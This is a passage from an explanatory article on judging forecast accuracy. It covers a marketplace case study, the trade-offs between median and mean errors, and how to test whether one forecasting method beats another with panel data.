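None of the six other methods was significantly better than the last-year method on the total, but all six were better for individual products. The researchers then added five pretrained models, and one of them, FlowState, was significantly better than the last-year method on the total. Of the twelve methods, the last-year method ranked second on the total and last for individual products, where a simple smoothing method ranked first. The pretrained models' training data may have included the M5 data, but that can't explain why the six simple methods were also better than the last-year method for individual products.

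The choice of method can matter for a total. In the M5 competition itself, the best entries beat the organisers' reference methods by the widest margins at the highest levels of aggregation, and by only a few percent for individual products. Those entries were sophisticated global models, whereas most methods in the replication were simple. The gain from a better method at each level depends on which methods are tested.

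If cancellation causes the reversal, the reversal should be weaker where individual series are already smooth. Islam and Mohammed tested this on 304 monthly series of overnight stays in Australia, divided by region and purpose of travel. As before, the last-year method ranked first for the national total and last for the individual series, but only one of the other six methods was significantly better than it on the individual series. The small number of series doesn't explain this, because between three and six methods were still significantly better when the researchers reduced M5 to 304 series.

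In tests on artificial data, the last-year method fell from first to last for single customers as individual spending became more erratic, but it stayed first or second on the total in 44 of 45 datasets. When spending became more erratic still, single customers' extreme purchases no longer cancelled out. The total then became erratic as well, and other methods began to beat the last-year method on the total too.

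The three real datasets and the simulations support the explanation, but another firm can't tell from them how large the effect will be. Islam and Mohammed tried twice, without success, to find a statistic that would predict the size of the effect from the data, so a firm has to score its forecasts at both levels to learn how large it is.

### Choosing a method for each customer

A firm can choose forecasting methods separately for each customer. At each origin, Field Nation's software scores every method on the customer's earlier test periods and averages the forecasts of the best three. Islam and Mohammed replayed this rule in the 5,832 cases with at least three earlier origins. The average RMSSE was 0.946 for the company's old method, 0.724 for the rule and 0.540 for the best method in each case, which nobody could have known in advance. The rule achieved 55% of the possible improvement.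 Using DeepAR for everyone achieved 52%, so choosing separately for each customer added little to the benefit of abandoning the old method.

The first version of this calculation showed the opposite, with the rule much worse than the old method. The researchers had divided the rule's root mean squared error by the reference forecast's mean absolute error, but had divided every other method's by the reference forecast's root mean squared error. Mean absolute error is never larger than root mean squared error. If a reference forecast is off by $0 in one month and $20 in the next, its mean absolute error is $10 and its root mean squared error is about $14, so the wrong denominator raises the score by 41%. The mistake was easy to miss because the result looked plausible. An analyst can catch it by running a known method through the code that scores combinations and checking that its score stays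 the same.

Islam and Mohammed also scored forecasts of a range of outcomes. On Field Nation, the methods' rankings for ranges and for single values had a correlation of only 0.39, and 0.02 for customers who bought occasionally. On M5 the correlation was 0.89, so the disagreement may be specific to Field Nation. Ranges meant to contain 95% of outcomes contained only about 74% for Field Nation's occasional buyers, and 68% for the M5 products with the most irregular sales.

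### Customers who never got a score

The customer ranking leaves out 3,892 of the 5,779 customers, or 67%. Field Nation does not forecast customers with less than 13 months of history, because a comparison with last year needs a value from last year. About 2,200 customers had enough history at some point, and 1,887 had enough at one or more of the test's origins. Islam and Mohammed report these counts and say that a ranking that silently dropped the excluded customers would describe a smaller and easier business.

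The market total includes everyone's spending, so the two columns of the first table cover different customers as well as different units. The split into groups partly addresses this concern, because it used all 5,779 customers and the company's method still fell from 5th to 17th. But even the finest split had about nine customers per group.

Customers scored at more origins count more in the overall average. The 1,887 scored customers produced 11,516 combinations of customer and origin, about six each, and the researchers averaged over these combinations. A customer with enough history at all eight origins therefore counts eight times as much as one with enough history only at the last. Averaging each customer's scores first, then averaging across customers, would weight customers equally.

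The ranking is therefore a guide to forecasting established customers, not evidence of which method would work best in a customer's first year. A firm with many new customers would need a separate cold-start test.

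## What do medians over periods and customers show and hide?

A median shows how large the error is in a typical month or for a typical customer, but hides how large the worst errors are. Suppose the median error over 1,000 customers is $15. Then at least half have an error of $15 or less, and the median would be the same whether the rest were off by $20 each or $20,000 each.

The mean depends on every error. If 1,000 errors have a mean of $15, they add up to $15,000, and the firm needs that total if each dollar of error costs it about the same. The median is more useful to a salesperson who wants to know how far off the forecast for an ordinary customer tends to be.

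### Why Armstrong and Collopy favoured medians

*Error Measures For Generalizing About Forecasting Methods* (Armstrong and Collopy, 1992) recommends medians for choosing between methods because a few unusual series can otherwise decide the result. Its example comes from the first M competition, which compared forecasting methods on 1,001 series. Arnold Zellner claimed that a Bayesian method was the most accurate because it had the lowest root mean squared error. Chris Chatfield later showed that five of the series dominated the ranking on that measure.

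Armstrong and Collopy made series comparable by dividing each error by the error of a "no change" forecast for the same series and horizon. Like the daily ratios in the previous section, these ratios become very large when the "no change" forecast is almost right. In their data, between 2% and 4% of the ratios for a single horizon were below 0.01 or above 10.

They dealt with these extremes in two ways. They Winsorized the ratios, meaning they capped them at those limits, much as *fev-bench* does. They also took the median, which they describe as an extreme form of trimming because it removes every value except the middle one.

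They then tested which measures rank methods consistently. They used 90 annual and 101 quarterly series from the competition, divided each set into five groups, and ranked 11 or 13 methods separately in each group. If a measure is reliable, the rankings should agree from group to group. The table gives the average correlation between the groups' rankings, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship:

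| Measure | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Root mean squared error | 0.20 |
| Median percentage error | 0.40 |
| Mean percentage error | 0.50 |
| Geometric mean of relative errors | 0.53 |
| Median of relative errors | 0.58 |
| Share of series on which the method beats "no change" | 0.70 |

Most of the improvement over the root mean squared error came from making large and small series comparable, and the median itself contributed little. For percentage errors, rankings by the median were less consistent than rankings by the mean, which surprised the researchers. For relative errors, the median did only slightly better than a geometric mean of Winsorized ratios.

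Armstrong and Collopy recommended the median of relative errors when few series are available, because it is about as reliable as the geometric mean and less affected by extreme errors. With more series, reliability matters less, so they preferred the median percentage error, which is somewhat easier to relate to a decision. *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy* reports that Fildes also recommended the median percentage error in 1992, and that the M3 competition later used median relative errors.

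They advised against medians for tuning a model and recommended the geometric mean of relative errors instead. When they developed a set of forecasting rules, the median hardly moved when they changed a rule. Suppose a change to a model cuts the errors of the 400 worst-forecast customers out of 1,000 from $100 to $50, and the median customer's error is $15. The median stays at $15, so the analyst sees no improvement.

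### Months first or customers first

A panel has errors for many customers over many months, so the analyst can take medians in more than one order, and the order can change the answer. These are the absolute errors, in dollars, for three customers over three months:

| Customer | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Customer's median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 8 | 1 | 8 |
| B | 8 | 1 | 8 | 8 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
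| Month's median | 8 | 1 | 1 | |

The same nine errors give these results:

| Calculation | Result | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Median over months, then over customers | $8 | The middle customer's usual error |
| Median over customers, then over months | $1 | The middle error among customers in a usual month |
| Median of all nine errors | $1 | The middle error among all forecasts |
| Mean of all nine errors | $4.10 | The total error of $37, shared equally among the forecasts |

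The first two results are both right, although they look contradictory. Two of the three customers get a poor forecast in most months, so the middle customer's usual error is $8. But A and B have their good months at different times. In months 2 and 3, two of the three customers have an error of only $1, so in most months, most customers get a good forecast.

A firm that makes each customer an individual offer should take the median over months first, because a customer who usually gets a bad forecast will usually get a bad offer. A manager who looks at all the customers once a month and wants to know how large the middle error usually is should take the median over customers first.

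If every customer has the same number of months, the mean is $4.10 in either order, but the median of the customers' medians can be anywhere from the lower quartile of all the errors to the upper quartile. Call this median $m$. At least half of the customers have a median of $m$ or more, and at least half of the errors of each of those customers are $m$ or more, so at least a quarter of all the errors are $m$ or more. By the same reasoning, at least a quarter are $m$ or less. A reader who knows only that a study reports "the median error" can't tell where in that range it falls.

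A firm can also average each customer's errors over the months, then take the median across customers. The averages are $5.67 for A, $5.67 for B and $1 for C, so the median is $5.67. The BuildingsBench results of Emami and colleagues are medians of this kind. A building's worst days count towards its own score, but the worst buildings barely affect the median. This suits a firm that wants an ordinary customer's figure to reflect occasional bad months.

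### A perfect score for forecasting nothing

A median can also give a useless forecast a perfect score. Take the occasional buyer from the previous section, but count units instead of dollars. The customer buys nothing in seven months of the year and 12 units in each of the other five, in no predictable order. One method always forecasts 0 and another always forecasts 5, which is the monthly average:

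| Forecast | Median absolute error | Mean absolute error | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 60 |
| 5 | 5 | 5.83 | 35 |

The forecast of 0 is right in seven months out of twelve, so its median error is zero, even though a supplier who relied on the forecast would never have anything in stock for this customer. The median error would still be zero if the customer bought 12,000 units in each of the other five months.

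As in the dollar version of this example, the mean absolute error narrowly favours 0 and the squared error favours the average.

The same thing happens with real sales. SAS's *The objectives of forecasting* (2012) describes a test by Teunter on 5,000 items that sold nothing in many or most periods. Forecasting zero every time had a lower error than a moving average, exponential smoothing, bootstrapping and three versions of Croston's method, which is designed for irregular demand. The article adds that forecasting zero is probably the wrong choice for a firm that wants to keep its customers supplied.

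### Which forecast has the lowest error?

The forecast with the lowest median absolute error is the midpoint of the shortest interval that contains half of the outcomes. To see why, take any forecast $x$ and draw an interval around it that reaches equally far up and down. Widen the interval until it contains half of the possible outcomes $Y$. Half of the errors are then no larger than the distance $r$ from the middle to either end, so this distance is the median absolute error:

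$$\text{MdAE}(x) = \min\left\{\, r : P(x-r \le Y \le x+r) \ge \tfrac{1}{2} \right\}$$

The error is smallest when the interval is shortest, so the analyst finds the shortest interval that holds half of the outcomes and forecasts its midpoint. For the occasional buyer, the seven zeros fit into an interval of length zero, so the best forecast is 0 and its error is 0.

The forecast with the lowest mean absolute error is the median outcome. Raising a forecast by $1 reduces the error by $1 for every outcome above it and adds $1 for every outcome below it, so the error is lowest when as many outcomes are above the forecast as below it. Mean squared error is lowest at the average outcome, where the shortfalls and excesses add up to the same amount, because each extra dollar of error adds more to the squared error when the error is already large.

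The three forecasts differ whenever spending is lopsided. Suppose a customer spends $10, $12, $14, $16, $20, $30, $40, $60 and $140 in nine months. Five of the nine amounts lie between $10 and $20, and no shorter interval contains five, so its midpoint is $15. The median is $20 and the mean is $38:

| Forecast for every month | Median absolute error | Mean absolute error | Root mean squared error |
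|---|---|---|---|
| $15 | $5 | $25.00 | $45.40 |
| $20 | $10 | $24.20 | $43.10 |
| $38 | $22 | $28.00 | $39.20 |

Each forecast is best on one measure. The customer spent $342 in total, so forecasting $15 every month would miss about 60% of that, and forecasting $20 would miss 47%.

*Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) shows how misleading an error measure can be when it doesn't match the forecast. The paper simulates 100,000 daily values of a volatile asset. A "statistician", who knew how volatile the asset was each day, forecast its true average for that day. A "pessimist", who knew nothing, always forecast 0.05. The pessimist had the lower mean absolute error (0.96 against 0.97), but the statistician had the lower mean squared error (5.07 against 7.61).

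Gneiting added a forecaster who knew what the statistician knew but forecast the median for each day. This forecaster's mean absolute error was 0.86, well below the pessimist's. The statistician had done badly because nobody had asked for a median, not because absolute error was the wrong measure in itself. Gneiting concludes that people who ask for forecasts should either announce the error measure in advance or say which quantity they want, such as the mean, and then use a measure on which that quantity scores best.

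Gneiting also considered a score that counts how many forecasts miss by more than a fixed distance. The best forecast on that score is the midpoint of the fixed-length interval that contains the most outcomes. For the median absolute error, the best forecast is instead the midpoint of the shortest interval that contains half the outcomes. In his simulation, values near zero are the most likely, so on any one day that interval runs from zero to the median. Its midpoint is only about 23% of the average value.

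In *Why the “best” point forecast depends on the error or accuracy measure* (2020), a commentary on the M4 competition, Kolassa describes a forecaster's knowledge of the future as a range of outcomes with their probabilities. The single number that best summarises that range depends on the error measure, so nobody can say which forecast is best without first choosing a measure.

This applies to choosing between finished models as well as training them. A firm that picks the model with the lowest mean absolute error will tend to pick one whose forecasts are close to the median. R-bloggers' *Are you sure you're precise?* (2019) points out that some people nevertheless treat evaluation as separate from estimation. Hewamalage and colleagues describe studies that train a new method to minimise absolute error and its rivals to minimise squared error, then compare them all by mean absolute error.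 The new method may win such a comparison without being any better at forecasting.

#### Forecasts that have to add up

A firm often needs its customer forecasts to add up to its forecast of total sales. *Do we want coherent hierarchical forecasts, or minimal MAPEs or MAEs?* (2022) shows that this is generally impossible if the firm also wants the lowest absolute or percentage error at both levels. Its example has two independent series with the same lopsided distribution. If they are two customers who each spend $200 a month on average, the best forecasts are:

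| Measure | Best forecast for each customer | Sum of the two | Best forecast for their total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error | $200 | $400 | $400 |
| Mean absolute error | $168 | $336 | $367 |
| Mean absolute percentage error | $69 | $139 | $267 |

Averages can be added up to get the average of a total, but medians usually can't when distributions are lopsided. The paper therefore recommends squared error for forecasts that have to be consistent between levels, or absolute error if high and low outcomes are equally likely, which is rarely true of individual customers' spending. The MASE and the WAPE have the same limitation because they are scaled absolute errors. The software company SAP warned in 2016 slides that tuning a model on either measure will bias its forecasts when outcomes are lopsided, especially for products that sell rarely.

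#### When errors in one direction cost more

Sometimes a supplier needs neither the average nor the median. Suppose the occasional buyer's supplier loses $9 for every unit it can't deliver and $1 for every unit it has to throw away at the end of the month. Over the year, it loses $540 if it stocks nothing each month (the median), $350 if it stocks 5 units (the average) and $84 if it stocks 12.

The best stock level in such a case is a quantile, the value below which a given share of the outcomes falls. With costs of 9 to 1, it is the 90th percentile, because at that level a further unit would be left over nine times for each time it was needed. Gneiting gives the matching error measure for a quantile $\alpha$:

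$$S_\alpha(x,y) = \left(\mathbb{1}[x \ge y]-\alpha\right)(x-y)$$

where $x$ is the forecast, $y$ is the outcome, and $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. With $\alpha=0.9$, a forecast that is one unit too low costs 0.9 and a forecast that is one unit too high costs 0.1. With $\alpha=0.5$, both cost the same, and the measure is half the absolute error. So a supplier with these costs should score its stock forecasts with $S_{0.9}$ instead of any of the measures in the earlier tables.

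### Mean and median in the marketplace data

The results from Field Nation, the marketplace for technicians in the previous section, show how much the choice between mean and median matters in practice. Islam and Mohammed reported both the mean and the median RMSSE over all combinations of customer and origin. The numbers in brackets are ranks among the 25 methods:

| Method | Mean RMSSE | Median RMSSE | Mean MASE |
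|---|---|---|---|
| DeepAR | 0.806 (1st) | 0.523 (2nd) | 0.932 (4th) |
| N-HiTS | 0.809 (2nd) | 0.536 (3rd) | 0.929 (tied 2nd) |
| TimesFM 2.5 | 0.831 (3rd) | 0.519 (1st) | 0.926 (1st) |
| Company's method | 1.090 (23rd) | 0.794 (22nd) | 1.216 (22nd) |
| Last year's value, unadjusted | 1.100 (24th) | 0.830 (23rd) | 1.235 (24th) |

DeepAR ranks first by mean error and TimesFM ranks first by median error, but the company's method is near the bottom on both. Islam and Mohammed conclude that a few extreme cases can't be responsible for the ordering, which is convincing for the low rank of the company's method. DeepAR has a 26% lower mean error and a 34% lower median error than that method, so replacing it would help in ordinary cases as well as in the worst ones.

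The order of the top models is less certain. One of the two neural networks, DeepAR or N-HiTS, had the lowest mean in each of the researchers' random redraws of the customers. But TimesFM has the lowest median. It also has the lowest mean MASE, which uses absolute errors instead of squared ones, so either change is enough to put it first. The networks' scores also leave out customers with too little history for them. The two best medians differ by only 0.004, which is a poor reason to prefer either model.

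Some methods moved further. AutoTheta, a traditional statistical method, fell from tenth by the mean to 18th by the median, and Chronos-Bolt rose from 15th to ninth. The two rankings still have a correlation of about 0.92 across all 25 methods. Islam and Mohammed found a similar pattern when they ranked methods by median error on the Walmart data from M5. The last-year method was still last for individual products, but its rank varied more at the higher levels.

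A scaled error below 1 does not necessarily mean that a method beat the reference forecast during the test. The company's median score is 0.794, but the reference forecast, which uses last year's value, has a median score of 0.830. The company's median is therefore only about 4% lower than the reference's, not 21% lower as a comparison with 1 would suggest.

Other evidence suggests that the choice of error measure matters more with few series. *On the selection of forecasting accuracy measures*, a large empirical study of methods' average ranks, found only small differences between measures. Armstrong and Collopy compared the rankings from their six measures and found an average correlation of 0.34 with 18 annual series and 0.68 with 90. The rankings by root mean squared error and by median relative error had a correlation of −0.31 with 18 series and 0.79 with 90. A firm with a few dozen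 large accounts can therefore expect more disagreement between measures than Field Nation had with almost 1,900 customers.

### Rare large errors

The main objection to medians is that rare large errors may be the ones the firm most needs to know about. Armstrong and Collopy acknowledge that their study leaves out such cases, including floods, power shortages and the cash flow of a company short of money. Such a company can absorb a $20 error on every customer, but it might fail if it doesn't foresee losing its ten largest.

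Suppose one method is off by $20 for each of 100 customers. Another is off by $15 for 90 of them and by $500 for the other ten:

| Summary of the 100 errors | First method | Second method |
|---|---|---|
| Median | $20 | $15 |
| Mean without the highest and lowest 10% | $20 | $15 |
| Mean without the highest and lowest 5% | $20 | $41.90 |
| Mean after reducing errors above $100 to $100 | $20 | $23.50 |
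| Mean of all errors | $20 | $63.50 |
| 95th percentile | $20 | $500 |

The second method looks better by the median and much worse by the mean. The second and third rows are trimmed means, which average the errors left after removing a fixed share at each end. A trimmed mean uses more of the data than a median, so it responds better to small improvements in a model. But the result depends on how much the analyst removes. Trimming 10% removes all the large errors, while trimming 5% leaves half of them.

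The fourth row uses errors Winsorized at the top, so large errors still count, but a $500 error counts no more than a $100 error. Armstrong and Collopy see an advantage in keeping some information about extreme errors, although the analyst has to choose sensible limits. The median requires no such choice, which they say makes results easier to compare between studies.

The 95th percentile of the errors shows most directly how badly forecasts can miss. Five percent of customers have an error at least that large. Reporting it beside the median shows the error for a typical customer and for a badly forecast one separately. With 100 customers, though, the 95th percentile depends on only the five or so largest errors, so it can change a lot from one test to the next.

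A median can also hide a method's failure on one kind of task if the method does well in most cases. In EnergyBench, one linear model trained on two years of data and weather forecasts had errors 53 to 82% below the baseline's for prices, wind and solar output, but 51% above the baseline's for total demand. Only four of the 22 series measure total demand, so the median over all the series would be the same if the model's errors on those four were ten times larger. Genov and colleagues let visitors to their website choose between the mean, median and geometric mean, but use the geometric mean in their own tables, partly because it penalises a model that fails on one series.

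A few large errors can distort the mean much more than the median, as they did for the Danish hydropower series in the previous section. A mean far above the median is therefore a reason to check the largest errors one by one. If the cause is a duplicated invoice, the firm should correct the record, and if it is a denominator close to zero, a different measure will help. If the firm really lost a large account that the model expected it to keep, the error should stay in the result.

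In the Field Nation data, the mean RMSSE was 28% to 60% above the median for every method, so large errors were a problem for all of them. The gap was widest for TimesFM, which had the lowest median. A firm that mainly wants good forecasts for ordinary customers could reasonably choose TimesFM, but a firm more worried about large misses would want to see TimesFM's worst cases first.

In *Generalization and Communication Issues in the Use of Error Measures*, a reply to their critics, Collopy and Armstrong asked whether a richer set of measures would improve the selection of methods and answered "probably not". More measures make it harder to name a winner, and they let an analyst pick whichever one favours a preferred method. The firm can avoid this by deciding before the test which measure it will use to choose a method, and using the others to check for losses it could not afford.

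## How sure can one be that one method beats another?

A firm can compare two methods on thousands of forecasts and still be quite unsure which one is better, because many of the errors come from the same few periods. With 2,000 customers and eight forecast periods, it has 16,000 comparisons. But anything in one period that happened to suit one method probably affected hundreds of customers at once.

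### How much evidence 16,000 comparisons contain

Let $d(i,t)$ be method A's loss minus method B's for customer $i$ in period $t$. The loss is whatever measure of error the firm has chosen, such as the absolute error in dollars. A positive difference means that B was more accurate. The difference can be split into four parts:

$$d(i,t) = \mu + a_i + b_t + r(i,t)$$

The constant $\mu$ is B's true average advantage, which the firm wants to know. The customer effect $a_i$ is positive if B suits customer $i$ unusually well, for instance because the customer buys regularly. The period effect $b_t$ is positive if B does unusually well for all customers in period $t$. The remainder $r(i,t)$ is everything else. A recession that raises both methods' errors equally doesn't change the difference between them, so $b_t$ includes only period effects that favour one method over the other.

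With $N$ customers and $K$ periods, the average difference is

$$\bar d = \mu + \frac{1}{N}\sum_i a_i + \frac{1}{K}\sum_t b_t + \frac{1}{NK}\sum_i\sum_t r(i,t)$$

The average of $n$ independent values, each with variance $V$, has variance $V/n$. If the effects are all independent of each other, their variances add up:

$$\text{Var}(\bar d) = \frac{V_c}{N}+\frac{V_p}{K}+\frac{V_r}{NK}$$

Suppose the variances of the customer effect, the period effect and the remainder are $V_c = 4$, $V_p = 1$ and $V_r = 25$. With 2,000 customers and eight periods, the variance of the average is 0.002 + 0.125 + 0.0016, or about 0.129. The standard error is the square root of this, \$0.36. An analyst who treats all 16,000 differences as independent would calculate $\sqrt{30/16{,}000}$, or \$0.04.

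The 16,000 differences therefore hold about as much information as 233 independent ones. If the two methods were equally good and the effects followed a bell curve, the analyst using the wrong standard error would declare a winner about 81% of the time, instead of the intended 5%.

| Customers | Periods | Standard error | Standard error if all differences were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8 | $0.44 | $0.19 |
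| 2,000 | 8 | $0.36 | $0.04 |
| 20,000 | 8 | $0.35 | $0.01 |
| 2,000 | 32 | $0.18 | $0.02 |

More customers can't replace more periods. Even with unlimited customers, the standard error would still be $\sqrt{1/8}$, or about $0.35$, while four times as many periods would halve it.

### Overlapping forecast windows

The eight periods in this example are independent, but the forecast windows in a rolling-origin back-test often overlap. Take the firm with 60 months of data again, which makes six-month forecasts and tests them on 24 different months. Suppose that each month has its own independent effect on the difference between the methods, whichever origin the forecast came from, and that the average effect over six months has a variance of 1. With enough customers to ignore the other terms, the standard errors are:

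| Step between origins | Origins | Standard error if the origins were independent | Actual standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 4 | $0.50 | $0.50 |
| 3 months | 7 | $0.38 | $0.52 |
| 1 month | 19 | $0.23 | $0.53 |

Moving from four origins to 19 slightly raises the actual standard error, although it seems to halve the uncertainty. The error rises because the windows overlap, so months in the middle count more often than those at the ends. In practice the extra origins may help a little, since in a given month one method can do better at a short horizon and the other at a long one.

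Period effects can also be correlated without any overlap, for instance if one method does badly throughout a recession. If the correlation between neighbouring months is 0.5 and halves with each further month, 24 months provide only about as much information as eight or nine independent ones.

### The Diebold-Mariano test

The usual test of whether two methods are equally accurate comes from Diebold and Mariano, who published it in 1995. For a single series with $T$ test periods and a horizon of $h$, it works like this:

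1. Calculate the difference in loss, $d_t$, for each period.
2. Take the average, $\bar d$.
3. Estimate how much the differences vary, including any correlation between neighbouring periods:

$$\hat\sigma^2=\hat\gamma_0+2\sum_{j=1}^{h-1}\hat\gamma_j,\qquad \hat\gamma_j=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=j+1}^{T}(d_t-\bar d)(d_{t-j}-\bar d)$$

4. Divide the average by its standard error:

$$DM=\frac{\bar d}{\hat\sigma/\sqrt{T}}$$

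5. If the result is above 1.96 or below −1.96, reject the hypothesis of equal accuracy at the 5% level.

Step 3 includes $h-1$ neighbouring periods because forecasts whose windows overlap miss the same surprises.

Suppose the differences for twelve two-month-ahead forecasts are 4, 5, 3, 1, −1, 0, 2, 4, 3, 1, −2 and −2 dollars. Their average is $1.50. Since $\hat\gamma_0$ is 5.25 and $\hat\gamma_1$ is 2.98, $\hat\sigma^2$ is 11.21, the standard error is $0.97 and the test statistic is only 1.55. Ignoring the correlation would give a standard error of $0.66 and a statistic of 2.27, which would look significant.

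With so few periods, even this is too high. The software company Aptech gives a correction by Harvey, Leybourne and Newbold, which multiplies the statistic by

$$\sqrt{\frac{T+1-2h+h(h-1)/T}{T}}$$

The factor is 0.87 for 12 periods and a two-month horizon, which lowers the statistic to 1.36. It is 0.77 for 24 periods and a six-month horizon. Aptech's version of the test also gives less weight to correlations between more distant periods, a common way to keep the estimated variance from turning negative.

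The test allows for correlation over time but not between customers. An analyst who applies it to 16,000 pooled differences, as though each were a separate period, will make the mistake described above.

### Tests for panels

Qu, Timmermann and Zhu (2023), in *Comparing Forecasting Performance with Panel Data*, solve this by averaging over customers first. For each period, the analyst calculates the average difference

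$$\bar d_t=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}d(i,t)$$

and then applies the Diebold-Mariano test to the resulting series. However closely the customers' errors are related within a period, the relation is already part of $\bar d_t$, so nobody has to model it. The price is that the test needs many periods, and that correlation between periods must fade with time. Islam and Mohammed used a similar check on their marketplace data, and their results survived it. The check leaves out the term $V_c/N$, so its conclusion applies to the customers in the test, not to others who might join.

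With few periods, Qu and colleagues suggest dividing the test into blocks of time and treating each block's average as one observation. The blocks must be long enough, or far enough apart, to be nearly independent. Suppose the 2,000 customers' average differences in eight half-years are:

| Half-year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average difference | $1.80 | $0.20 | −$0.60 | $1.40 | $0.90 | $2.10 | −$0.30 | $0.50 |

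The overall average difference is $0.75, with a standard error of $0.34 calculated from the eight values. The $t$ statistic is therefore 2.2, below the 2.36 needed for significance at the 5% level with eight values. If the standard error had been $0.04, the evidence for a difference would have looked overwhelming.

The paper also describes a randomization test. If the methods are equally accurate, each block's average could just as easily have had the opposite sign. The analyst therefore tries all $2^8=256$ combinations of signs and counts how many give a total further from zero than the actual $6. There are 18, so the $p$-value is 0.07, again not quite significant.

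Dividing customers into groups is riskier than dividing time into blocks. The test then assumes that the groups are independent, but a recession or price rise affects customers in every region. In simulations where all units shared a common shock, a group test designed for a 5% false-alarm rate had a rate of 15 to 20% with five groups and 27 to 29% with ten. Qu and colleagues brought the rate close to 5% by first removing the correlation between the groups' averages.

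They also tried tests from Akgun and colleagues' *Equal Predictive Ability Tests Based on Panel Data* (2020), which was written with shocks such as the global financial crisis in mind. Only some versions of the tests allow for such shocks. When units within each of five groups shared shocks, a version that ignored them typically gave more than 40% false alarms with 50 units and more than 70% with 100. Adding more periods did not fix this. The version that allowed for shared shocks gave about 10% false alarms with 50 periods and 6% with 1,000.

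A comparison can use a single period if both methods are equally exposed to that period's shocks, which then cancel out of the difference. Qu and colleagues found that such a test has about the right rate of false alarms but is much less able to detect a real difference than tests that use all the periods. A firm rarely knows that its methods are equally exposed. For example, a method that copies last year's sales will react differently to a price rise than one that follows recent months.

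The researchers applied their tests to 30 years of forecasts by the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the survey firm Consensus Economics. They mostly found no significant difference in accuracy for economic growth, except at the peak of the financial crisis in 2008, when the IMF was more accurate. The IMF's forecasts of current-year inflation were significantly better, mainly because of its forecasts for less advanced economies. An average over all countries and years would have hidden the 2008 exception and the role of less advanced economies.

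### Luck in the training data

A method can also do well throughout a test because its model happened to get good coefficients from the training data. This luck lasts until the model is re-estimated, so the variation between test periods doesn't fully reveal it. The Diebold-Mariano test can then show a significant difference between equally good methods. Corrections exist, but they require knowing how each model was estimated, which a firm that buys forecasts seldom knows.

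Demetrescu, Hanck and Hoga (2026), in *A robust test for equal predictive accuracy*, avoid the problem by looking at short stretches of the test. They calculate the average difference over every run of $\tau$ consecutive periods and take the largest, in either direction:

$$M=\max_{j}\;\frac{1}{\hat\omega\sqrt{\tau}}\left|\sum_{t=j+1}^{j+\tau}d_t\right|$$

where $\hat\omega^2$ measures the variation in the differences, much like $\hat\sigma^2$ above. They rescale $M$ to account for the number of windows, since the largest of many values is likely to be high by chance. The threshold is then $-\log(-\tfrac12\log(1-\alpha))$, which is 3.66 at the 5% level.

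Short test windows make errors in the estimated coefficients less important, because chance variation in an average over $\tau$ periods shrinks roughly with $1/\sqrt{\tau}$, while the error in coefficients estimated from $R$ periods shrinks with $1/\sqrt{R}$. With windows of nine periods and 200 periods of training data, the chance variation is nearly five times the coefficient error, other things being equal, so the coefficient error hardly matters.

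The researchers tested this on simulated forecasts from equally good models, fitted in three ways. Instrumental variables are a technique for predictors that are correlated with a model's errors, and LASSO and ridge are forms of regression that shrink the coefficients towards zero. A correct test would give 5% false alarms in every cell:

| How the models were fitted | Diebold-Mariano: 50 training, 200 test periods | Robust test: same data | Diebold-Mariano: 200 training, 50 test periods | Robust test: same data |
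|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary least squares | 5% | 8% | 7% | 2% |
| Instrumental variables | 45% | 15% | 22% | 5% |
| LASSO and ridge | 22% | 12% | 10% | 2% |

The robust test is clearly better when errors in the coefficients matter, though in the worst case shown it still gives three times as many false alarms as it should. When the models are fitted by ordinary least squares and judged by squared error, the older test does well without correction.

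Because the new test looks at short stretches, it is also good at finding brief advantages. Demetrescu and colleagues found that professional forecasters of the US economy tended to beat simple statistical methods mainly in recessions, which are short, and did about equally well in calm times. But the test is less sensitive to a small, steady advantage, because each stretch contains only a fraction of the data.

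It is also designed for one series of differences. A firm could apply it to the averages over its customers, but the researchers did not test that use, and their shortest simulated test had 50 periods. With 24 test months, their rule for the window length, $0.3\,T^{0.65}$ rounded down, would result in a window of only two months.

Clark and McCracken (2011), in *Advances in Forecast Evaluation*, distinguish between tests of whether a model would be more accurate if its coefficients were known perfectly and tests of whether it is more accurate with coefficients estimated from the available data. The results can differ when a large model contains a smaller one as a special case. The extra predictors may have real value, but if the firm has too little data to estimate their coefficients well, the smaller model will forecast better. The first kind of test can then favour the larger model even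 though its measured error is higher. A firm that has to forecast next month with the data it has should use the second kind.

### Resampling customers, periods or both

A bootstrap estimates uncertainty by drawing new samples from the data, with replacement, and recalculating the result each time. If B beats A in nearly all the samples, the result doesn't depend on a few lucky cases. The analyst must keep both methods' errors on the same forecast together in each draw, so that the comparison stays paired.

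With a panel, the analyst can draw single errors, whole customers, whole periods, or customers and periods together. In the example with 2,000 customers and eight periods, the standard errors would typically be about:

| What the analyst draws | Standard error | What the result can support |
|---|---|---|
| Single errors | $0.04 | Neither new customers nor other periods |
| Customers, with all their periods | $0.06 | B is better for similar customers in the same periods |
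| Periods, with all their customers | $0.33 | B is better for the same customers in similar periods |
| Customers and periods | $0.34 | B is better for similar customers in similar periods |

Redrawing customers keeps the same eight periods in every sample, so it can't show how much the period effects matter. Islam and Mohammed, for example, could not tell from their redraws of customers whether the company's method would rank as low in other years.

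The analyst can draw both customers and periods using a method from Owen's *The pigeonhole bootstrap* (2007). The errors form a table with a row for each customer and a column for each period. The analyst draws rows and columns separately and keeps the cells where they meet. If a sample includes a customer twice and a period three times, it includes that customer's error for that period six times.

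No resampling method gives exactly the right variance for data of this kind, according to a proof by McCullagh cited in *Regression Analysis of Proportion Outcomes with Random Effects* (2018). *Asymptotic results under multiway clustering* (2018) shows that the pigeonhole bootstrap is still valid for averages when the numbers of rows and columns are large. The bootstrap tends to count the remainder too often, and *Bootstrapping data arrays of arbitrary order* (2011) finds that its estimated variance is about three times too high when there are no customer or period effects. This hardly matters in the example, because the remainder contributes so little.

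Having only eight periods is a bigger problem. It makes the bootstrap slightly understate the variance, which is why drawing periods gives $0.33 instead of $0.36. It also makes the estimate unreliable, because one unusual half-year can change it a great deal.

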